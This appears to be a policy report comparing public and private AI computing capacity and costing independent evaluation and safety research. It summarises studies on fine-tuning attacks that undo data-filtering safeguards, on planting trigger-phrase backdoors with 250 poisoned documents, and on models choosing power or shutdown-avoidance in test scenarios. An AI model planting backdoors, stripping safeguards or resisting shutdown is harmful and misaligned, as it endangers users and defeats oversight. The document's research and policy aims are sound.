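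A latecomer might be able to skip many of the experiments by reading what others have published, training on the output of better models, or knowing that an approach works because somebody else has made it work. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Final runs took up about 23% of MiniMax's research computing, compared with 10% at OpenAI, which fits the idea, but only 12% at Z.ai. Denain and Wu think that figures from three companies, with wide margins of error, are not enough to settle the question.

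MiniMax and Z.ai are a more useful comparison for public machines than OpenAI is. At rents of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, MiniMax's $141 million would have bought 47 to 94 million GPU-hours, and Z.ai's $216 million would have bought 72 to 144 million. At 80% use, Isambard-AI can deliver about 38 million a year and JUPITER about 168 million, which is more than either sum would have bought. The EU therefore has a machine large enough to support a developer of that size, if it turned away almost everyone else. Z.ai's real total may be higher, because its disclosed costs don't fully capture some of the hardware it leases and owns.

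Whether a government should want its own model is a separate question from oversight. A public developer could open its training process to outside researchers, which companies rarely do, but that would not let them study the companies' own models.

### What developers don't publish

All of these comparisons rely on estimates of training compute, which are least reliable for the models that matter most. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about runs of 10^27 FLOP, notes that developers often keep the exact figure secret. Epoch AI rates its estimate for ByteDance's Doubao-pro as high-precision because it could work from the size of the model and its training data. It calls its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, "speculative". That estimate partly assumes that the model was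 similar in scale to its competitors, and Epoch AI thought the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26.

Newer models would be even harder to train on public machines. Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet Grok 4 remained the largest known run late in 2026. If the trend had continued for a year after Grok 4, somebody would have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the middle of 2026. Training it on JUPITER would take nine and a half years at 35% utilisation. Outsiders can't tell whether a company trained such a model and kept the figure private, growth slowed, or companies put more of their new chips into experiments and serving customers.

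Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. It finds that the most expensive training run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023, after inflation, which puts its cost in the hundreds of millions of dollars. There may well have been a billion-dollar run by now, but there is no public estimate of one.

Satellite images and financial filings have made private data centres easier to measure than private training runs. An outside researcher can find out roughly how many chips a company has at a site and how much electricity they use, but not how many of those chips it used to train its latest model, or for how long.

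### How the gap moves by 2030

Private sites are due to grow quickly before the gigafactories open. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In mid-2026 it projected that Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana would reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Colossus 2 had 1.1 million in July 2026, so the companies' plans imply that growth will slow somewhat, to a doubling every ten months.

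The first gigafactories will probably open in 2028 and will likely expand in 2029 or 2030 if the expansion is funded. The table assumes that these plans are all completed on time. Its upper figure for 2030 assumes that private sites keep doubling in size every ten months after Hyperion, and its lower figure assumes that nobody builds anything bigger than Hyperion.

| Date | Largest private site (H100-equivalents) | Largest site with public money in the EU or UK | Ratio |
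|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 1.1 million | 24,000 (JUPITER) | 46 |
| Late 2028 | At least 3.7 million | 40,000 (gigafactory at opening) | At least 92 |
| 2030 | 3.7 to 19 million | 100,000 (expanded gigafactory) | 37 to 190 |

The gap will therefore probably double by 2028. After that, it depends more on companies than on governments. If the private record kept doubling every seven months, it would reach about 40 million H100-equivalents by 2030, and the ratio would be 400. Belfield drew on a 2024 forecast of similar scale, in which the largest training run of 2030 could use 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a data centre with tens of millions of H100-equivalents and about 5 gigawatts of power. He expected such a site to cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors may refuse to pay that much, or the electricity may not be available, and either would make the lower end of the range more likely. Delays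 to public machines would raise the ratio.

When Epoch AI launched its tracker of large data centres, it estimated that the biggest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If that run lasted 90 days, an expanded gigafactory would need more than six years to repeat it, and the whole of AIRR at its 2030 target would need nearly six. Isambard-AI would need about as long today to repeat Grok 4's training run. Even if the UK government multiplies its computing power by 20 in five years, as it intends to, it could still need several years of machine time to repeat the newest model's training run.

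The public machines could still train models that are large by today's standards. An expanded gigafactory could complete a 10^26 FLOP training run in about five weeks, and in early 2025 Epoch AI's data contained only one model trained with more compute. If trends hold, Epoch AI expects more than 200 such models by the start of 2030.

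## How much computing does independent evaluation need, and what has been done on public machines?

Testing a finished open-weight model usually takes between ten and a few thousand GPU-hours. Training small models from scratch to find out what causes a behaviour takes about 20,000 GPU-hours per model, and a full study can take hundreds of thousands. Isambard-AI, which can deliver about 38 million GPU-hours a year, has supported research at several of these scales. That research explains how models in general come to behave well or badly, rather than judging a product that a company sells.

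The table puts the main tasks side by side. The third column is only a yardstick, since no tester gets the whole machine.

| Task | GPU-hours | Time on all of Isambard-AI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 short answers from a model with 100 billion weights | 11 | 7 seconds | Estimate |
| One attempt to undo the safeguards of a model with 6.9 billion weights | 10 | 7 seconds | Based on reported run times |
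| 1,000 attempts at a 100-step agent task | 110 to 5,700 | 1 minute to 1 hour | Estimate |
| Keeping a model with 405 billion weights loaded for a month | 8,600 | 1.6 hours | Estimate |
| Training one model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch | 20,000 | 3.7 hours | Reported |
| Training 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion weights | 200,000 | 37 hours | Estimate |

### Short questions and long agent tests

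Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model takes roughly two operations per weight for every token, according to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. For a test of 20,000 answers, at 500 tokens per answer on a model with 100 billion weights, the computation is:

20,000 answers × 500 tokens × 10^11 weights × 2 ≈ 2 × 10^18 FLOP

One of Isambard-AI's GH200 chips would finish in about 11 hours if it ran at 5% of its peak 16-bit speed. The 5% is a cautious guess, because chips generating text one token at a time spend much of their time fetching weights from memory. Using a second model of the same size to grade the answers might double the computing needed.

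Memory is a bigger obstacle than time here. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 100 gigabytes, slightly more than the GPU memory of one Isambard-AI chip, so the tester needs at least two chips.

Agent tests need far more computing, because the model takes many steps and has to keep track of them all. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record of the task. If the model rereads the whole record at every step, it processes 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of about 5 million. Software can avoid most of this by saving the results of earlier reading (caching), which leaves about 100,000 new tokens to process.

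For 1,000 attempts, the same model would need about 110 GPU-hours with perfect caching and 5,700 with none. A task with ten times as many steps would need ten times as many GPU-hours with caching and about a hundred times as many without it. Testers' costs therefore rise as models take on longer tasks, even if the price of each token falls.

Testers who use commercial models pay in money instead. In 2025 the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, led by Princeton University researchers, ran 21,730 agent attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or roughly $1.84 per attempt, compared with perhaps a cent for a short answer. Running every attempt ten times to measure how much the results vary by chance would cost about $400,000, an amount that OpenAI's $1 million in credits for NAIRR would cover only twice.

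### Fine-tuning a model to undo its safeguards

Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so safety testers have to try retraining it too. Recent experiments suggest that this takes little computing.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues asked whether a developer could protect an open-weight model by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary web text and some on a filtered version. The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data.

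The team tested the models on biology questions that experts had chosen as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. On a multiple-choice version with four options, where guessing would score about 25%, the strictly filtered model scored 35% and the unfiltered one 43%. When the models had to complete a statement without seeing the options, they scored 24% and 36%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the filtered model scored less than two percentage points below the unfiltered one.

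The researchers then tested their safeguard by fine-tuning the filtered models on the kind of text they had removed. The protection lasted for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than protections that other developers add after training. It didn't stop a model from using dangerous information in its prompt.

This defence is weaker than it sounds because an attack is cheap. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack takes close to 10 hours on an Nvidia H200 and costs about $50. A rough calculation gives about the same time. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so 305 million tokens on 6.9 billion weights come to 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP. An H100, which has the same processor as the H200 but less memory, can do this in about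 ten hours at 35% utilisation.

Maiwald and colleagues then measured the effect of filtering training data directly, using a different kind of model. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, and biologists use them to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained versions with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, leaving viral proteins out of the training data for some of them. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect grew with the size of the model.

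Fine-tuning on the missing viral proteins restored the lost ability. The model with 3 billion weights was the most expensive to fine-tune, taking 12 to 20 H100-hours, or $47 to $79. By the six-operations formula, originally training that model took something like 240 to 400 times as much computation. The smallest models had recovered by the first checkpoint the researchers tested.

These prices leave out the cost of finding suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues cite a cost of over $200,000 for building the biology datasets and tests they used. Dangerous material might be even harder for an attacker to assemble. The gap between data and computing costs is smaller for proteins, since most of the relevant sequences are public. For both text and proteins, computing costs less than data, whether for an attacker or a tester.

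The compute needed rises with the size of the model. The same attack on a model with 100 billion weights would take about 144 GPU-hours at 35% utilisation. One failed attack proves little, because a better attack might succeed. O'Brien and colleagues say that tests like theirs give only a lower bound on how badly a model could behave. A careful tester would try many datasets and settings, and 50 attempts would take about 7,200 GPU-hours. A UK Gateway award of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover that, if the tester can split the model across enough chips to train it.

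### Studying a model's internals

Running a model and reading its internal signals takes hardly more computation than running it alone. The difficulty is keeping a very large model in memory for weeks while a researcher thinks of experiments, and moving the data afterwards.

The 405-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it needs at least three Isambard-AI nodes, or 12 chips. Reserving those chips for 30 days uses 8,640 GPU-hours, nearly a whole Gateway award, even if they are idle while the researcher writes code.

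The US National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) avoids much of this waste by letting many researchers share one loaded copy of a model. Northeastern University leads the project, which NSF supported with a $9 million grant in 2024. It uses machines at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which houses Delta, one of the NAIRR pilot's supercomputers.

A researcher uses NDIF's software library, NNsight, to write a short program that specifies which layer of the model to read and whether to change the signal there before the model continues. NDIF runs the program on the machines that host the model and sends back the results, so the researcher doesn't need to own a GPU. For example, a researcher could record the signals when a model answers a question honestly, insert them while it answers a different one, and see whether the answer changes.

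Running the analysis beside the model also avoids copying a lot of data. A typical model with 70 billion weights has about 80 layers, and each produces about 8,000 numbers per token. Storing these at two bytes each takes 1.3 megabytes per token, or 13 terabytes for 10 million tokens.

Europe has a smaller version, called eDIF. Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany hosts it on its own GPU cluster instead of a EuroHPC supercomputer. In a pilot reported in 2025, sixteen researchers tried it on models with up to 70 billion weights. They complained about long downloads of internal data and occasional interruptions, but otherwise had a good experience.

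These services give evaluators white-box access to large open-weight models they couldn't otherwise load. But the operator chooses which models to host and can see what experiments its users run. A tester who wanted to examine a newly released model would have to wait until the operator added it.

Some research on models' internals requires much more computing. To make a model's internal signals easier to interpret, researchers often train an extra model that breaks them into simpler parts. Google DeepMind did this for its Gemma 2 open models in a 2024 project, Gemma Scope, and reported using over 20% of the computation needed to train OpenAI's GPT-3. That is about 50,000 H100-hours at 35% utilisation. DeepMind released the extra models publicly, so other researchers don't have to repeat the training for Gemma 2.

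### Training models from scratch as experiments

The experiments that need the most computing in this field are those on training itself. To find out whether some part of the training data causes a behaviour, a researcher has to train one model with that part and another without it, keeping everything else the same. Testing a finished model can't replace this, because the tester can't remove data the model has already been trained on.

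In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) used this method to study whether AI models learn to misbehave from science fiction about hostile machines and technical writing about deceptive ones, both of which are common online. They compared four models with 6.9 billion weights each. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

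The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios, each with a choice between one good action and one bad action. In many, the bad action offered the model more power or a way to avoid being shut down. The artificial documents covered situations like those in the first set below. The researchers wrote no documents for the second set, to test whether what the models learned from the documents also applied there.

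| Training data | Bad choices, first set | Bad choices, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added stories of AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Added stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The second set is the fairer test because the model had been trained on thousands of documents about scenarios similar to each one in the first set. The good stories helped just as much on the second set, while the bad ones made no difference. A model choosing at random between the two options would pick the bad one half the time, so the 45% may partly reflect a small model that doesn't understand the question. That would not explain the drop to 6% as easily.

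The difference also remained after the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good stories chose badly 9% of the time, and the ordinary one 34%. However, the models trained on good stories scored two to four percentage points lower on general tests.

Each full training run took about 20,000 H100-hours. Tice and colleagues took the starting point for their ordinary model from the *Deep Ignorance* project, so their other three main models would have needed about 60,000 H100-hours in total. They also found an approach that needs less compute, in which they added the good stories only in a brief stretch of extra training at the end. After assistant training, the resulting model made bad choices 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model that had the stories from the start. Based on its share of the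 tokens, the extra stretch would take only about 36 GPU-hours.

The results of training depend partly on random choices, such as the order of the data, so researchers usually repeat a run with different random seeds to check that an effect is real. Tice and colleagues could not afford to do this, which limited what they could prove. Five runs of each of the four models would take about 400,000 GPU-hours. That is just over three days on the whole of Isambard-AI and less than a third of the largest award on the UK's Open Access route, so public compute could substantially improve the evidence.

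Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) repeated their runs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study, a collaboration between AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, examined what happens if somebody plants malicious documents on web pages that developers later use for training. The documents taught the model a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it misbehave only when its input contains a particular phrase, in this case by producing gibberish.

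Souly and colleagues tested earlier researchers' assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data and ran every combination with three random seeds, for 72 models in total.

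One hundred poisoned documents weren't enough for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size. For the largest model, that was 0.00016% of the training data. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they needed no more poisoned documents. The attack would therefore get easier as training sets grow, because there would be more places to plant the same number of documents.

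Training all 72 models took about 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the six-operations formula, or some 200,000 H100-hours at 35% utilisation. The nine largest models account for almost three-quarters of that. Experiments that test how an effect changes with scale need so much computing because the largest one or two model sizes use most of it.

Souly and colleagues saved computing on their other experiments by starting from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points during training. The team took a model with 6.9 billion weights halfway through its training and continued for a few hundred steps, about 0.2% of a full run, with poisoned data. The number of poisoned documents again mattered more than their percentage of the training data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers did not test whether it would survive the safety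 training that developers normally add.

A small job can need more machine time than its operation count suggests. The filtering for O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% as many operations as training one model, but it occupied 80 H100s for a day and a half. That is 2,880 GPU-hours, about a seventh of the hours for a training run. Part of the filtering ran on ordinary processors, so the GPUs may have been idle for much of that time. Programmes charge for idle hours too.

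### Which machines did the work?

It is easy to give Isambard-AI too much credit for these studies, because acknowledgements often list several machines without saying what each one did.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues thank the private company Prime Intellect for help with faulty hardware during training. The cloud company CoreWeave donated GPUs for developing the filters, and Isambard, the public machine, made the fine-tuning attacks possible. Isambard therefore handled only a small share of the computing, while the training runs, which took nearly all of it, apparently took place elsewhere. Tice and colleagues thank both the Bristol centre that runs Isambard-AI and Cambridge Inference, but do not specify which runs each supported.

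It is less clear how much of the poisoning study ran on public machines. *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026), an account of London Tech Week by a member of the Bristol centre's staff, reports that a senior British official cited the study as an example of AISI's work on Isambard-AI. Souly and colleagues acknowledge Isambard-AI but are more specific about Baskerville, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Birmingham, which they used for the Pythia experiments. The researcher who ran the 72 training runs was affiliated with Anthropic and ETH Zurich, so the largest models may well have been trained on a company's chips.

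The clearest case of a large safety project on Isambard-AI is *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team work at Geodesic Research, a group in Cambridge that relies on philanthropic funding. They say that AISI, which has its own guaranteed track on AIRR, gave them access to the machine. Their access shows that AISI can share computing time with researchers outside government, though one co-author was an AISI employee.

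All five studies in this section have at least one co-author from AISI, so they are good evidence of what the institute and its partners can do with public machines. They are much weaker evidence that an evaluator with no connection to AISI could be awarded the same computing time through UKRI.

O'Brien, Young and colleagues used public chips, but they also used credits from OpenAI and Anthropic to write training documents and grade answers, and one author works at OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected the results, which did not strongly favour the method. But a team that uses public GPUs can still depend on a model developer for the models that grade its answers.

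The poisoning study, the protein models, the three new models in *Alignment Pretraining* and at least four full training runs for *Deep Ignorance* took around 360,000 GPU-hours in total, based on a mix of reported figures and estimates. Running all this work on Isambard-AI would have taken about 1% of what the machine can deliver in a year.

### What can small models show about frontier models?

Training a model with 6.9 billion weights in *Deep Ignorance* took about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, Grok 4 took about 16,000 times as much. Tice and colleagues say their models are well behind the frontier and can't carry out the long, multi-step tasks in which a capable model might deceive its users. They tested which actions the models chose in writing, not whether the models could carry out a harmful plan.

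The poisoning experiments show that a few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, which would be worrying even if it held only for small models. The size of the models tested matters more for the stronger claim that a frontier model would need no more documents than a small one. That claim extrapolates from a trend that Souly and colleagues found in models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Training the largest of these took about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 25,000 times as much.

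In Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, however, filtering did more damage to the targeted ability as the models grew, and the damage was harder to undo. This suggests the safeguard might be sturdier in much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for fewer steps than its original developers had, so the exact rate at which these effects grow with model size is uncertain.

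Researchers can get closer to the frontier by starting from somebody else's large open-weight model. O'Brien, Young and colleagues did this with a 120-billion-weight base model from Nvidia's Nemotron family. They were studying a known problem in which a model that learns one narrow bad habit, such as giving reckless medical advice, starts to behave badly in general.

They tried to tie the bad behaviour to a label. They first trained the model on documents explaining that AI systems behave badly only in a special mode, which they named with an invented word. They then fine-tuned it on reckless advice about medicine, money and extreme sports, while telling it that it was in that mode. When tested without the label, the model gave bad answers to similar questions 21% of the time, against 49% for a model that had not first been trained on the documents. On broader tests of bad behaviour, the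 rates were 17% and 41%.

The first step used 600 million tokens. If every weight were used for every token, this would take about 350 H100-hours at 35% utilisation. This type of model uses only some of its weights at a time, so the step needs less arithmetic than that, although splitting a large model over many chips wastes some of their speed. Either way, the step takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a model with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

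The result didn't transfer well to other sizes. With the same settings, the method did not work consistently on a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights and had mixed results on one with 550 billion. Simply telling the model during training that it is supposed to give harmful advice worked as well or better. Telling the model it was in "sandbox mode" also brought back some of the bad behaviour. If a method can fail between 120 billion and 550 billion weights within one family, it is risky to assume that a finding from a model with 6.9 billion applies to the best commercial models.

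Public awards could support experiments with considerably larger models than researchers have used so far. The biggest Open Access award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, could train two models with about 85 billion weights each, one with the data under study and one without it, at the 20 training tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used. At the 80 tokens per weight used in *Deep Ignorance*, each model would have about 43 billion weights. Grok 4's training would still be hundreds of times larger than that of any of these models.

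A researcher who starts from an open-weight model can't control what the developer trained it on, so this method works for questions about later stages of training but not for questions about the original data. Training from scratch gives that control, but at a smaller scale. A convincing case about frontier models probably needs both methods, with the same effect appearing at several model sizes in each.

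### Safety research and the evaluation of a product

These studies examine how training data shapes behaviour or how long a safeguard lasts, not whether a particular company's chatbot is safe to release. The poisoning study comes closest to testing a commercial product. In it, Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own fine-tuning service and found the same pattern as in open models.

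The two kinds of work can help each other. A regulator who knows that 250 documents can plant a backdoor has reason to ask a developer how it checks its training data, and a tester who knows this has reason to doubt that ordinary questions would reveal the backdoor. But a product evaluation has to examine a named version of a model, finish while people still use it, and start again when the developer changes it.

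Independent evaluation needs less computing than the research does. Testing one open-weight model with 100 billion weights in use at a time would take about 7,500 to 13,000 GPU-hours for twenty sets of short questions, 1,000 agent attempts and 50 fine-tuning attacks. That is less than a single training run in *Alignment Pretraining*. Testing ten such models a year would take 75,000 to 130,000 GPU-hours, at most about a third of one percent of Isambard-AI's yearly output.

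Larger models and longer agent tasks would raise the figure. Some open-weight models have a trillion weights or more but use only a fraction of them for each token, so they need many more chips to hold the weights but not proportionally more arithmetic. A tester could easily use ten times the estimated hours on one model by repeating long tasks until the results were statistically reliable. Even then, for open-weight models, the hours would take up a few percent of one British machine's capacity. Getting those hours at short notice, with staff who know how to use them, is likely to be harder than finding the capacity.

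## Do the programmes mainly subsidise research and industry?

As far as the published figures show, they mostly do. The two largest British calls offered up to 16 million GPU-hours for science and AI development, and neither listed AI evaluation as a priority. The University of Bristol picked ten projects to show what Isambard-AI did in its first year. Two of them studied AI security, and AISI was a partner in both. NSF has published totals for the US NAIRR pilot without a breakdown by field. The EU describes its AI Factories mainly as help for companies.

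A programme's stated purpose, its awards and the capacity it leaves behind are separate matters, and they don't all point the same way.

### What the programmes are for

The UK has published budgets for several of its allocations, and these show what the government wants its machines to do.

| Allocation | GPU-hours | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| Innovator | 2 million | Larger teams from universities, industry and elsewhere |
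| AI for Science | 8 million | Five priority sciences and AI-driven discovery |
| AI Open Access | Up to 8 million | The same fields |
| Turing AI Pioneer fellows | Up to 6 million over three years | Research fellows, about 500,000 hours each |
| Sovereign AI companies | Up to 1 million per company | Start-ups that the Sovereign AI Unit backs |
| AISI | No published figure | Testing and research by the government's own institute |

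The fellows' hours come from UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*. The Open Access budget comes from the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026). AI for scientific discovery is the closest of the call's six priority areas to evaluation. The other five are sciences such as fusion and medicine.

A study of whether an AI model for chemists gives reliable answers could probably have fitted a priority area, but a team studying whether a general chatbot helps hackers would have struggled, because fit with a priority area was the reviewers' first listed criterion. Testing ten open-weight models a year would take roughly 75,000 to 130,000 GPU-hours, or 1% to 2% of this one call, so making evaluation a priority area would have taken very little compute from the other fields.

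In its 2025 roadmap, DSIT argued that earlier allocation systems had prioritised keeping machines busy over getting results, and it promised to back "big bets over small wins". An evaluation rarely looks like a big bet, because its best outcome may be that a model does nothing alarming, which gives the government no product or discovery to announce. However, DSIT kept the option of using AIRR for urgent needs, including "security scenarios", so testers might get machines quickly if a dangerous model appeared.

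The Sovereign AI Unit's pilot call in June 2025 was slightly more open to oversight work. One of its four areas was AI for defence and national security, where some security testing might have qualified. The others were biosciences, materials and fundamental AI research, especially AI for robots and other physical systems. Only research groups in universities and public bodies could apply.

The unit has since moved towards companies. The UK government has named six with access to AIRR and said the unit was talking to about 30 more. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, successful companies get up to 1 million GPU-hours each. If all 36 or so got the maximum, they would use almost everything Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. That is very unlikely, but it shows how large the company track could become, and AISI's share remains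 unpublished.

AIRR as a whole has a similar stated purpose. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026), an entry the UK's own contact point submitted, describes AIRR as a response to a shortage of public computing and as support for AI innovation and the government's growth agenda.

The EU's programme is more openly aimed at industry. EuroHPC JU describes the AI Factories' support as free, customised help for small firms and start-ups. Its *AI Factories services* says that Pharos, the Greek factory, focuses on the same groups, while MIMER, the Swedish one, offers industrial users AI "on tap" and includes gaming among its sectors. LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories* also presents the calls as support for AI start-ups and businesses. But industrial innovation projects can use at most 30% of EuroHPC's share of machine time, so the shared supercomputers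 probably still do more work for scientists than for firms.

### What the awards went to

Any count of awards depends on how one sorts the projects. In the count below, a project belongs to AI safety, security or evaluation if its main aim is to find out how an AI system fails, how someone could attack or misuse it, or whether it meets an agreed standard. Projects that mainly build or improve AI systems count as other AI research, and those that use AI to study something else count as other sciences. These categories don't depend on who leads the project, because a company can do medical research.

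The University of Bristol describes ten Isambard-AI projects in enough detail to sort them this way.

| Main subject | Projects | Machine time given |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security or evaluation | 2 | None |
| Other AI research | 3 | At least 730,000 GPU-hours |
| Other sciences, including medicine | 5 | About 1 million GPU-hours, nearly all for one company |

Universities led seven of the ten projects. Prima Mente, a start-up that develops AI to diagnose dementia from blood tests, led one, and AISI and the non-profit Geodesic Research led the two security projects. Projects in other sciences range from heart disease research to a system that monitors 200 dairy cows for signs of illness.

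In one borderline case, a team from Manchester and University College London used 50,000 GPU-hours to check whether general-purpose forecasting models predict financial data as well as their promoters claim. They do not, and models that the team trained on financial data did better. The project is counted here as other AI research because the team built over 600 models of its own, but a less strict coder would call it an evaluation, which would raise the total to three.

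These ten are a promotional selection from about 1,000 projects, so the 20% share is weak evidence about the rest. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be between about 3% and 56%.

Shares of machine time are even harder to estimate, because only five of the ten descriptions include it. The hours in those five total about 1.7 million GPU-hours. By the previous section's estimates, the main training runs in the two security projects took about 260,000 H100-hours. If all of that ran on Isambard-AI, which is doubtful, security would account for roughly 13% of the combined hours. The true share across the whole machine is probably much lower, unless AISI also does a lot of unpublished testing.

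The largest figure is also uncertain. The University of Bristol says that Prima Mente had a million GPU-hours and trained a model with 100 billion weights on 80 trillion tokens. By the usual formula of six operations per weight per token, this training would take about 38 million GPU-hours, a full year of Isambard-AI's output. The model may use only a small part of its weights for each token, or 80 trillion may be the number of tokens available, not the number processed so far.

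American data support an even weaker estimate. NSF and the Department of Energy announced the first 35 NAIRR projects in May 2024. Axios' *NSF, DOE announce first AI research resource awards* (2024) highlighted deepfake detection, AI safety and medical diagnosis. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* mentioned language model safety and privacy-preserving synthetic data, as well as aquatic science and crop pests. Some of the projects clearly concerned safety, but a few examples can't show what share of the 35 did.

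According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), the pilot's website describes these projects, so they could be sorted by field. That breakdown would be a poor guide to the roughly 765 projects that followed, because the pilot's first call made safe and trustworthy AI its top priority. By the time there were 150 awards, the areas NSF listed included AI innovation, cybersecurity, agriculture, healthcare and wildfire detection. NSF's latest total of over 800 projects is not broken down by field, machine time or type of organisation.

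For the EU, the comparison uses only the intended users. The numbers of factories and access routes do not show how many hours went to testing.

### The subsidy critique

Critics mainly worry that public computing programmes strengthen the companies they are supposed to counterbalance. In October 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), two American research institutes that study technology's effects on society, urged the NAIRR task force to recommend against shared computing altogether.

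Researchers who criticised the National AI Research Resource argued that the AI boom came less from scientific breakthroughs than from computing power and data that a few companies control. They thought the government could not build comparable infrastructure in the short or medium term and would have to license it from those companies. Cloud services also come with their own tools, which shape how people do research, so users would learn the companies' methods and tend to treat work that needs the most chips as the most advanced. In their view, public money would expand the companies' infrastructure and power, making them harder to regulate. FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech* summarised their objection, which was that the programme would subsidise the tech giants that control the infrastructure.

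As evidence of what the backers intended, the two institutes quoted John Etchemendy, a director of the Stanford AI institute that had campaigned for the resource. He had told *Science* that building a supercomputer centre would be a huge mistake because the centre would be obsolete within a few years.

The prediction that the machines would be privately owned has mostly been wrong so far. All of the first 35 NAIRR projects ran on publicly supported supercomputers, 27 on systems funded by the NSF and eight on the Department of Energy's. The UK and the EU bought their own machines. Etchemendy's warning also looks overstated, since an hour on Isambard-AI costs no more than the cheaper rented hours. The prediction may prove more accurate in future, because the NAIRR Pilot also offers credits from cloud vendors, the UK plans to rent cloud capacity, and the EU's gigafactories will be private.

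The prediction about dependence is more accurate for chips than for clouds. Nvidia made roughly four-fifths of the GPUs in AIRR and a similar share of those in EuroHPC's four largest working machines. The UK government counts Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Dell and HPE as partners in AIRR, alongside UKRI and the two universities.

DSIT has promised to avoid relying on one supplier, reserve some capacity for new kinds of chip and make work easy to move between systems. Cambridge's move from Intel to AMD chips, which run most PyTorch code written for Nvidia, suggests that, at least for ordinary work, users are less locked in than the critique implies.

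The sums are also too small to entrench any supplier by themselves. The £1 billion for AIRR's expansion, spread over five years, is less than half a percent of what the largest cloud companies planned to spend on infrastructure in 2025. Any help the programmes give the dominant suppliers comes more from training thousands of future customers than from buying chips.

The last step in the argument, that private firms keep the gains, is partly official policy. The guidance for Britain's Open Access call doesn't require firms to share any later profit. At £2 per GPU-hour, Prima Mente's award is worth about £2 million. British subsidy limits tighten as work gets closer to a product. In the Open Access call, computing could make up at most 70% of a small firm's project costs for industrial research and 45% for experimental development, so a small firm doing development would have to put in more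 than the computing was worth. For medium-sized firms, the limits were 60% and 35%.

Companies can also benefit from public safety research. According to the University of Bristol, OpenAI has used Geodesic's artificial training documents in its own experiments. Few people would object, because safety research achieves little if developers ignore it.

Later critics have worried more about the policies around the machines than about who owns them. *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, notes doubts about whether public investment is large enough to matter in such a concentrated industry. The institute and the think tank Common Wealth argued that public compute would benefit the public only as part of a wider effort to shape the market. The institute also found that governments' aims, which range from economic competitiveness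 to innovation in the public interest, can conflict.

ai@cam (2025), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes a more specific complaint. It says that Britain invests in compute and research without connecting them to public bodies that would commit to using the results. It suggests using public services such as the NHS as early customers for British AI firms. In a related brief, ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* warns that public spending can deepen dependence on established technology companies and leave "temporary access to technology rather than lasting capacity".

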